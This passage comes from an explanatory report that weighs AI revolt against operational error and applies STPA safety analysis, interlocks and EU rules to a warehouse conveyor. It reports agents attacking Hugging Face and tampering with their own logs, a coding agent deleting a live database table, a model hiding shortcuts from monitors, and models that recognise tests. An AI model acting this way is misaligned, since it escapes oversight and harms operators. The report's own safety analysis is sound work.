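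On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at 9% with those efforts, 8 points lower than under business as usual. The category closest to ordinary error, "lack of capability or robustness", covers AI systems that fail to perform reliably. With mitigations, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe and only five more than 10%. Lack of capability or robustness was not one of the five, so its figure lies between 5% and 10%.

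By these estimates, misalignment is at most about twice as likely as unreliability to cause a catastrophe, and it could be slightly less likely. The averages are too imprecise to support a confident ranking. For example, dangerous capabilities had the highest chance of catastrophe among the five most severe risks under business as usual, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%.

The misalignment figure covers reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as well as revolt, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a revolt. One panel member's example of an AI pursuing its own goal was a coding agent that deletes a table from a live database while carrying out a task. The PocketOS accident was similar, and it may have been mostly an ordinary error.

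The scale's top level also groups a million deaths with an existential threat to humanity, even though people could recover from the first and perhaps not from the second. The argument for treating revolt as a special danger depends on that difference.

Many small errors might also reach the top level through financial losses. If a million companies each lost $20,000 a year to AI mistakes, they would lose $100 billion in five years. MIT FutureTech, one of the research groups behind the study, asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk, which leaves open whether to add up small losses. At least one expert added them up when rating discrimination, and doubted that mitigations could keep the cost under $20 billion a year.

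The percentages may also all be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. If the panel exaggerated every risk equally, its ranking could still be right. But misalignment's rank is less certain than that of risks with a track record, such as cybercrime, because experts disagreed more about it.

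MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached that level. This is a reason to act on most of them, but it doesn't help in choosing among them.

The ranking also changed with the question asked. Overreliance and unsafe use came 8th when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th when the experts who knew each risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks are more salient to experts from other fields, or that experts care about harms the severity scale misses. The second explanation could apply to overreliance, because part of its danger is that it leaves nobody able to catch the next error. An expert who counted that effect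 under other risks would rate overreliance itself as mild.

The panel did not rate how easy each risk would be to reduce, so its results are only weak evidence about tractability. The experts' estimate for misalignment fell by 8 points, or almost half, when they assumed mitigations, but they may have lowered a high number further simply because there was more room to lower it. The panel's results also don't specify what the mitigations were or what they would require. An 8-point reduction would be much more attractive if it took a few hundred researchers than if it meant closing half the world's data centres.

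### Two narrower surveys

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance about a more extreme outcome, and they published the results in 2021. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among the ways it might have happened. Their average answers, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding, were:

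| How the catastrophe happened | Share |
|---|---|
| One system quickly became superintelligent and took over | 16% |
| Many systems learned goals of their own, sought influence and took over | 16% |
| Many systems pursued badly chosen targets until people had lost most of their control | 18% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

The first two rows are close to this report's meaning of a revolt and together make up about a third of the total. The third is goal misspecification on a global scale. Accidents had no row of their own, so a respondent who expected one had to put it under "something else" or, if it started a war, under war. The survey is useful as a record of how specialists pictured the danger before AI agents were widely used. It does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, because respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had already happened.

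*Expert Survey* (2025) scored approaches to research on AI reliability and security out of 25 by multiplying respondents' ratings of each approach's importance and tractability. Forecasting AI capabilities scored highest, and six of the ten highest-scoring approaches involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Research on how AI agents interact also scored well, a year before the agents at Hugging Face began recruiting each other.

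Better tests would help against either failure. A warehouse company needs to know what its system can do, both to decide whether to trust it with a conveyor and to judge how much damage it could do in a revolt. But the scoring method can't represent very large differences in harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, an approach to preventing a million-unit loss can score at most five times as high for importance as one to preventing a hundred-unit loss, even though the first loss is 10,000 times as large.

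### Revolt first, because there may be no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Scientists normally solve hard problems by trying something, watching it fail and trying again. Yudkowsky argues that this method will not work for a system intelligent enough to kill everyone, because developers have to get its goals right on the "first critical try". They can experiment on weaker systems first, but what works on those may fail on the more capable one.

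If this is right, the company in the break-even example has to work on preventing revolt before anyone can show that the work is necessary. It can learn about accidents by having them, but it would not survive the revolt that would teach it the most.

The argument for giving revolt priority is weakest where it relies on severity alone. If the assumed harm from a revolt rises from a million units to a trillion, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 10 billion a year. No amount of evidence could show that the real chance was lower than that, so revolt would come first whatever anyone discovered. The same reasoning would justify putting any imaginable catastrophe first, provided it was bad enough. People who want to give revolt priority therefore need a reason to think it reasonably likely, which Carlsmith tries to provide.

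It is also uncertain how abruptly the chance to learn would disappear. Researchers who write AI takeover scenarios talk about "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the danger in time, and the incidents of 2026 may turn out to be examples. But a developer can respond to a warning by training away the visible behaviour without fixing its cause, which would make later failures rarer and harder to see. Similarly, when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts less but kept taking them.

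Some people who have worked on the strongest models share the worry about losing control. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It listed several dangers, including a loss of control over autonomous AI systems, which could result in human extinction. The signatories asked companies to let staff raise such concerns without retaliation. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its track record.

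These warnings are a good reason to take the problem of control seriously, since the people who gave them knew more about the models than outsiders did. They are weaker evidence about revolt, because a company can also lose control of agents that are only trying to get a good test score, as OpenAI did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Error first, because it is already happening

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, compares actual incidents with the framework of the influential 2016 paper its title refers to. That paper had treated accidents largely as technical problems in how a system learns. Raji and Dobbe found that this framework covered only part of what went wrong, and they argue that the analysis must also include the people and institutions around a system. In the warehouse accident, a technical account would explain why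 the system misread the gate, while theirs would also examine why the company let one inference restart a belt.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades and through many decisions by the organisations that adopt it. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the major risks. In their view, a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one. They recommend making society resilient enough to absorb many kinds of failure, including ones nobody predicted.

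Resilience is attractive to a company that can't estimate the chance of a revolt, because it is useful even if that chance is zero. A warehouse that can run by hand for a day will cope with a bad update, a power cut or a rebellious system.

But the argument that systems have to prove themselves on small jobs has two weaknesses. A system that behaved well to gain more authority would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem for developers to solve, which is reasonable only if developers can detect it. A system can also do harm before anyone gives it a job. OpenAI had not yet released the main model in the Hugging Face attack and was still testing it.

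That attack also shows why "already happening" is a less decisive argument for prioritising accidents than it was in 2023, when there were few other failures to cite. By the end of 2026, AI systems were also knowingly breaking rules on real networks, so a company that ranks failures by what has already happened should put knowing violations high on its list. Hägele and colleagues, who expect future failures to look more like accidents, have likewise advised worrying relatively more about reward hacking.

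### Both, because they share causes

A company in a hurry will test its sensors less thoroughly and spend less time looking for hidden goals in its AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition among developers can make organisations careless, which makes both accidents and rogue systems more likely. On this view, whether to prioritise revolt or error matters less than whether anyone has the time and authority to stop an unsafe system.

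The Delphi panel gives this view some support. It rated "competitive dynamics", a race that leads developers to release unsafe and error-prone systems, as one of the five most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. After reading other people's reasons, one expert concluded that many of the worst scenarios could be traced to cutting corners on safety and pressure to deploy, and revised their estimate. With mitigations, the panel's figure fell to 7%, below the 9% for misalignment. The panel seems to have thought that a race was unusually dangerous but possible to slow down, though the fall is ambiguous in the same way as the one for misalignment.

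When accidents and revolt share a cause, one measure can reduce both, which can change the best choice. In the case where an engineer on accidents saved 50 units a year and an engineer on revolt saved 10, suppose the company could instead limit what its AI system can do without approval. This might cut accidents by 45% and the chance of revolt by 1%. It would be slightly less effective against accidents than the engineer working on them, but it would save 55 units in total, making it the best use of the money.

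The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by more than 100 experts, also treats the two failures as related. It groups reliability problems and loss of control under "malfunctions", separate from malicious use and from effects on society as a whole. It doesn't rank the two or make specific policy recommendations. A ranking would have been hard to agree on in any case, since the writers included both Kapoor and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, who works mainly on loss of control.

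Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that makes the choice difficult. Some AI risks are already causing documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Deciding whether to wait for more evidence is much harder for revolt than for error, because evidence about revolt comes mostly from tests, which models increasingly recognise. A government that waited for conclusive proof of rebellious intentions might find that proof harder to obtain as models improve.

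Working on both failures has limits because the remedies sometimes conflict. A more capable model should misread fewer gates, but if it has the wrong goals, it will also be better at pursuing them. Giving a system more information about the building would prevent some errors, but the system would also learn more about how its operators could shut it down. Slower deployment and tighter permissions help against both failures, but a company that has already adopted them still has to decide which failure its next engineer should work on.

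### Different priorities for operators and developers

Which failure an additional engineer should work on depends on who employs them. A warehouse company that rents a model from a developer can't retrain it or examine its internal activity, so an engineer there would learn little about hidden goals but could do a great deal about dusty sensors and excessive permissions. The developer can't inspect every customer's sensors, but it can study the model before anyone else uses it, and a dangerous tendency that it misses will reach all its customers at once.

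The Delphi panel divided responsibility similarly. Across nearly all 24 risks, it assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. For unreliable systems, one expert held the company deploying the AI primarily responsible for choosing a suitable use. The same expert raised their rating of developers' responsibility because developers have to tell customers what a model can reliably do and, in the expert's view, fail to do so.

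Most large companies say little in public about either failure. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, collected mostly in early 2026, for acknowledgements of the same 24 risks. Of the 100 largest, 18% acknowledged that AI systems might fail to perform reliably and 2% acknowledged misalignment. That order is sensible for companies that mainly use AI, but only two of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among those 100 acknowledged misalignment, while 11 acknowledged discrimination.

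If silence means neglect, the case for work on revolt is stronger, because a neglected problem often has easy first steps that nobody has taken. But a company can work on a risk without publishing anything about it, and Saeri and colleagues measured only what companies disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both do a good deal of research on misalignment, were not in the sample because neither was listed when the researchers drew it up in December 2025. Silence is stronger evidence of neglect among the companies that rent these models. They can't study a model's goals themselves, but they could ask the developer what it has found, and few of their annual reports suggest that they have.

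## How to plan for operational errors

A warehouse company that rents its AI system can't retrain it, but it can plan for the system's mistakes. Engineers have done this with other machines for decades, and one of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits software particularly well. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA because older methods mainly identify parts that might break. STPA also identifies ways an accident can happen when every part works as its designers specified. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and confused staff among the causes the method can find.

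The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced a brief false signal, which engineers expected but nobody had mentioned in the software's requirements. The software took the signal for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

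### The conveyor accident, step by step

The analysis starts with the losses that the company wants to prevent:

- L1: death or injury
- L2: damage to goods or equipment
- L3: late deliveries

The company then lists the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that would lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances:

- H1: a belt moves while somebody is within its reach (L1)
- H2: parcels pile up on a belt (L2, L3)
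- H3: a belt that should be carrying parcels stands still (L3)

A dusty sensor doesn't belong on the list of hazards because it is a cause, and a team that starts from causes can easily overlook the less obvious ones. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "no belt may move while somebody is within its reach". The team then adds a second constraint that if a belt does move with somebody in reach, it must stop before it can seriously injure them. Neither constraint requires a particular device, so the team can still compare a camera with a padlock.

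The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. In the warehouse, the shift supervisor sets the AI system's targets and can switch it off. The AI system sends commands to the motor controller, which runs the belt. Badge readers, cameras and motor sensors send information to the AI system, which reports parcel counts to the supervisor.

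Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, and this one shows two. The supervisor has the authority to stop a belt but sees only parcel counts, so they wouldn't know when to stop it. The technician knows best whether the cage is occupied but can't control the motor.

The team then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in particular circumstances. A command can be unsafe in four ways. For two of the AI system's commands, they are:

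| | "Restart the belt" | "Hold the belt still" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Parcels stay where they are after the jam has cleared (H3) | The belt keeps running as the technician climbs in (H1) |
| Given | The belt starts with somebody in reach (H1) | The belt stops while other belts keep feeding it (H2) |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The belt starts before the technician has climbed out (H1) | The belt stops only after the technician has reached in (H1) |
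| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply to a single command | The hold ends with the technician still inside (H1), or continues long after they leave (H3) |

Each entry has to describe the actual circumstances, whatever the controller believes about them. "The belt starts with somebody in reach" is correct, but "The system restarts the belt because it wrongly thinks the cage is empty" is not, because it includes a cause. This rule is particularly useful for AI because the correct entry covers all five versions of the warehouse accident, from the dusty sensor to the revolt. Before deciding which kind of failure to expect, the team can require that the belt never start with somebody in reach.

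Only in the last step does the team ask why an unsafe command might occur, or why the equipment might fail to carry out a safe one. Each cause leads to a requirement:

| Cause | Example in the warehouse | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing information | Dust covers a sensor | A blocked or silent sensor means the cage counts as occupied |
| Right information, wrong conclusion | The system infers from a swinging gate that the technician has left | A person counts as present until their badge leaves the cage |
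| Flawed rule or objective | The objective counts parcels and omits people | An occupied cage overrides every target |
| Command from somebody else | A colleague presses the start button | Only the person who went in can release the belt |
| Safe command that has no effect | The system orders a stop but the motor keeps turning | The gate stays locked until a separate sensor confirms that the belt has stopped |

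Leveson and Thomas's list of causes includes a controller that receives correct information and ignores it, but has no separate entry for one that understands a rule and breaks it, as the warehouse system does in versions (d) and (e). A team analysing an AI system should add that entry. Another rule won't stop such a system, so the hardware has to keep the motor unpowered while anybody is within reach of the belt, whatever the AI system commands.

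### What the method costs and what it leaves out

In one handbook case, a team of eight used STPA on large motorised vehicles that carry aircraft parts around a factory. The work took three weeks and about 300 hours in total. The vehicles relied heavily on scanners to avoid hitting people. Workers elsewhere in the company had bypassed scanners that malfunctioned and held up production, and the team realised that the new vehicles would still drive with their scanners switched off. The next driver would have no way of knowing the scanners were off. The team proposed a warning light or sound for disabled scanners, and motors that stop when they meet unexpected resistance. A search for broken parts could easily have missed this danger, because it comes from how people respond to an inconvenient safeguard.

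Leveson and Thomas write that, in comparisons, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They have an obvious interest in this result, but the factory case makes it believable. STPA assumes the worst case throughout and doesn't estimate how likely each cause is, so a company that finds 40 causes needs some other way to decide which to deal with first.

The analysis is also harder to apply to AI agents, because it requires a list of the commands a controller can give. A conveyor controller may have a dozen commands, but there is no complete list for an agent that can write and run its own programs. PocketOS could hardly have analysed a deletion command that it didn't know its agent had permission to send. Restricting an agent's permissions makes the analysis possible and reduces the harm the agent can do.

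### What each safeguard can miss

The requirement to cut the motor's power calls for an **interlock**. A switch on the cage gate disconnects the motor while the gate is open, and no message from the AI system can reconnect it. But the switch detects only whether the gate is open, so if a colleague closes the gate with the technician inside, the power comes back on.

The lockout/tagout procedure deals with this problem. Before starting work, the technician disconnects the machine's power, puts a padlock on the disconnected switch, adds a tag with their name and keeps the key. The procedure is simple, but people still get it wrong. A worker may disconnect the wrong equipment or assume that somebody else has already disconnected the power. The handbook cites a study by the United Auto Workers, an American union, which attributed 83 of 414 deaths among its members between 1973 and 1995 to inadequate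 lockout/tagout procedures.

An interlock can also block something people urgently need to do. Aircraft have thrust reversers, which slow them after landing and are dangerous in the air, so software prevents pilots from using them until it detects that the aircraft is on the ground. In one accident, the runway was so wet that the wheels skimmed over the water, and the software didn't detect the landing. The pilots couldn't use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. An interlock is easier to justify on a conveyor, where an unnecessary stop usually causes only a delay.

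EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues against ever giving AI that role. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, takes a similar view of language models, advising that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including the warehouse's conveyors.

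**Limits on authority** restrict what a system can do. An AI system that predicts when a motor will need repair needs the motor's readings, but not the ability to start it. CISA recommends sending data from the industrial network to such a system without giving the system lasting access to that network. Limits on repetition help too. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. A warehouse could allow one automatic restart per jam and then require the system to call a person.

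These limits don't prevent a person from following bad advice. Requiring a supervisor's approval helps only if the supervisor can recognise a bad request, and false alarms make that harder. Suppose a camera system detects 99% of people in the cage and raises a false alarm in 1% of its checks on an empty one. If somebody is inside in one check out of 1,000, then 100,000 checks would produce 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. A supervisor who dismissed every alarm would be right about ten times out of eleven. CISA therefore advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often the real event occurs.

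**Reversible actions and backups** let a company recover from a mistake. CISA recommends keeping a record of the equipment's "known good state", so that staff can tell when to restore it from a backup. An agent that manages files could move them to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them. Backups fail if they share storage with the original, as PocketOS's did, or if nobody notices an error until every good copy has been overwritten. They also cannot undo an injury. It therefore makes sense to let the AI system reroute parcels freely, because staff can send a parcel back, but to put a separate safeguard on any command that moves machinery near people.

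**Staged deployment** gives a company time to find errors while the consequences are still small. CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, moving to realistic systems outside production, and only then testing in production. The warehouse's AI system could spend its first months proposing restarts while a person decided whether to carry them out. If it made 3,000 proposals and none was dangerous, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 proposals would be dangerous.

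At ten jams a day, that trial would take 300 days, and the developer might well have replaced the model by then. A trial also can't test conditions that don't occur during it. One that ran from April to September would miss the low winter sun that dazzles the cameras. CISA warns that a model can become less accurate when the process around it changes, so a good result won't stay valid indefinitely.

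**Practised human takeover** covers for the AI system when it is wrong or unavailable. Running the warehouse by hand for one shift a month would help staff keep the skills that automation erodes. CISA also suggests training them to check the AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and what they can see and hear. Human takeover works best against slow failures, such as a bad routing plan. It can't replace the interlock, because a belt can injure somebody within a second of starting, too quickly for a supervisor to step in.

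### When stopping is dangerous

These measures depend on a defined safe state, the condition that equipment should go to when something fails. The conveyor's safe state is stopped with the power off. But if the belt has already caught the technician's arm, cutting the power could leave them trapped, so a colleague also needs a way to release the belt by hand.

A normally safe manoeuvre can do harm in unusual circumstances. In San Francisco in October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to Claims Journal's *When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026), the taxi braked and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet because its systems had not detected her underneath. Pulling out of traffic is usually sensible after a crash. An STPA table would list it as unsafe when somebody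 is under the vehicle, and the designers would then have to find a way to detect a person there.

Some operations can't stop immediately. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A chemical reaction may go on producing heat after its cooling pump stops. If a controller on a power grid switches itself off, supply and demand can become unbalanced within seconds. On 13 November 2026, a network failure led the US Federal Aviation Administration to stop departures across the country. Officials said AI played no part in it. Aircraft on the ground could wait, but those in the air still needed people and equipment to guide them down, and all of them landed safely.

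The safe response in such cases is to hand control to something simpler. CISA recommends having a way to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and setting thresholds in advance for when staff should do so. For example, a water company might switch to a fixed-rule controller whenever the AI system's pressure readings differ from a gauge's by more than a set amount. The fallback can also fail, particularly if nobody has used it for a year and the plant has changed since, so staff need to test it under load.

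Incident reporting helps other sites avoid the same accident, provided the reports are complete. Cruise's first reports to US regulators did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, and the road safety regulator learned this from video it had requested. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. It later agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

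Companies also lose evidence by accident. Sensor readings and logs may be overwritten within hours, so the warehouse needs equipment that automatically saves the data from the minutes before any emergency stop, along with the model version that was running. CISA advises logging the AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from staff actions. Near misses are harder to capture. If the belt restarts three seconds after the technician climbs out, nobody may notice that anything went wrong. The company could have its software flag every restart within a minute of a badge leaving the cage, and have somebody review them each week.

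### Two safeguards with a shared cause

Since every safeguard can fail, companies use more than one. Suppose the conveyor has a gate switch and a light beam that detects people, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If they fail independently, both fail together with a probability of

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

But one event can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The same power fault might affect them, or the same contractor might wire both incorrectly. Suppose 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables the other as well. The calculation then has two parts:

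- shared causes: 10% of 0.01 = 0.001
- separate causes: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081

The total probability that both safeguards fail together is 0.001081, or about 1 in 900. That is roughly 11 times what it would be if they failed independently, and shared causes account for more than 90% of these joint failures.

Buying a third safeguard with the same weakness would improve the company's figure only to about 1 in 1,000. Reducing the shared portion from 10% to 1%, perhaps by giving each device its own power supply and installer, would improve it to about 1 in 5,000.

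Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner with this kind of flaw. Its ventilation was supposed to direct smoke away from the cabin if a battery malfunctioned, but the malfunction shut down the unit that powered the ventilation's controls, so the valves couldn't move. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

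Using one AI system to monitor another is particularly vulnerable to errors with a shared cause. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, and each misses one danger in 100, they might share half of those misses. Both would then miss about one danger in 200, which is only twice as good as having no monitor. The figure of half is invented, and a company would have to measure how often the two models make the same mistake.

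Leveson and Thomas's more basic objection to such figures is that software and people don't fail at random in the way the calculation assumes. A switch wears out at a fairly predictable rate, but a program with a missing requirement may work perfectly for years, then fail every time a certain situation arises. The arithmetic is therefore most reliable for switches and power supplies. For an AI system, it mainly shows why the product of two small numbers shouldn't be trusted.

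### Standards, guidance and law

As of December 2026, most of the rules written specifically for AI in dangerous equipment are either voluntary or not yet in force.

| Rule | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) | Electronic safety systems in general | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 10218 (revised 2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | Voluntary standard |
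| ISO 3691-4 (revised 2023) | Driverless industrial trucks | Voluntary standard |
| CISA's guidance (3 December 2025) | AI in operational technology | Voluntary guidance |
| EU AI Act, duties for critical infrastructure | AI safety components in services such as electricity, water and road traffic | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation, new requirements for AI | AI safety components in machinery | Binding by 2 August 2028 |

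IEC 61508 sorts safety systems into four levels according to how reliable they must be. For a safeguard that is rarely needed, level 2 means failing between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands, and level 3 means between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. If the switch and light beam were rarely needed, the pair would fall in the level 3 range with independent failures but only the level 2 range with a 10% shared cause. To qualify for a level, a system must also meet the standard's requirements for how a company designs, tests and maintains it.

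ISO 10218 applies to warehouses with robot arms, and ISO 3691-4 to those with driverless trucks. Such standards are voluntary but can acquire legal weight. Customers may require them by contract, and under EU product law a company that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. CISA's guidance has no such status and creates no new duties. CISA and its partners also point out that current AI standards are mostly written for office computing, so companies can't assume that a certified AI product is suitable for a plant.

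Older workplace law still applies. In the United States, for example, federal rules require employers to control hazardous energy during maintenance, usually through lockout/tagout, whether a person or an AI system normally starts the machine.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, make it accurate and robust, keep records, and design it so that people can oversee it. Companies that use these systems will have to assign competent people to that oversight and keep the logs for at least six months.

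Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The change took effect on 27 July, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The rules for high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used there is high-risk. For instance, a program that drafts a water company's letters would not count, but one meant to prevent dangerous pressure in the pipes probably would.

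Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, even those sold afterwards, as long as one unit was lawfully on the market in time. An electricity company could therefore install an exempt system in 2029. Frequent updates may bring many AI products under the law sooner, but providers have a reason to argue that an update is minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

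The warehouse conveyor comes under machinery law instead. The new regulation removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that serves as a safety component. Whether a system counts as one now depends partly on what its provider intends it to do. Software meant only to automate work or improve performance doesn't have a safety function. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety.

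The conveyor controller is hard to classify under this definition because its provider could describe it as a tool for moving parcels faster, even though a wrong restart could kill somebody. The warehouse company should do its own hazard analysis whatever the provider's label, since the danger comes from what the system can do rather than its stated purpose.

### Measures that also limit a revolt

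A company that has planned carefully for mistakes will also have some protection against a system that acts against it. An interlock that cuts the motor's power works the same way whether the system sends a restart command because it misread a gate or because it is trying to avoid shutdown. Limits on the system's authority also help in both cases, and staff who have practised taking over can more easily switch off a system they have begun to distrust.

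STPA needs little adjustment for this purpose. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts never to assume that a controller will obey the commands it receives, and a requirement that holds even if the controller disobeys is useful whatever the controller's motive.

Other measures protect against revolt only if the AI system can't alter them. Backups and logs have to be stored where it can't access them. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with records of their own actions. A supervisor who approves each restart needs a source of information other than the AI system, such as a direct view of the cage. Better sensors add little, because a system in revolt would already know the technician was there.

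The arithmetic for two safeguards assumes that failures happen by chance, with a modest share of common causes, so it also changes if the AI system acts against its operators. Such a system is a common cause of failure for every safeguard it controls, so five safeguards that all depend on its cooperation may protect the technician no better than one. The company should separately count the safeguards that would still work if the system did everything it could to restart the belt.

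A model that recognises tests would weaken staged deployment most. The calculation from 3,000 harmless proposals assumes that the system will behave in ordinary operation as it did in the trial. Such a model may not, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't help. The company could permanently require human approval for commands that might injure somebody, which would make ordinary operation much more like the trial. It can also rely more on equipment that works the same way whether or not it is being tested. For example, staff can open the cage gate every month and confirm that the motor loses power.
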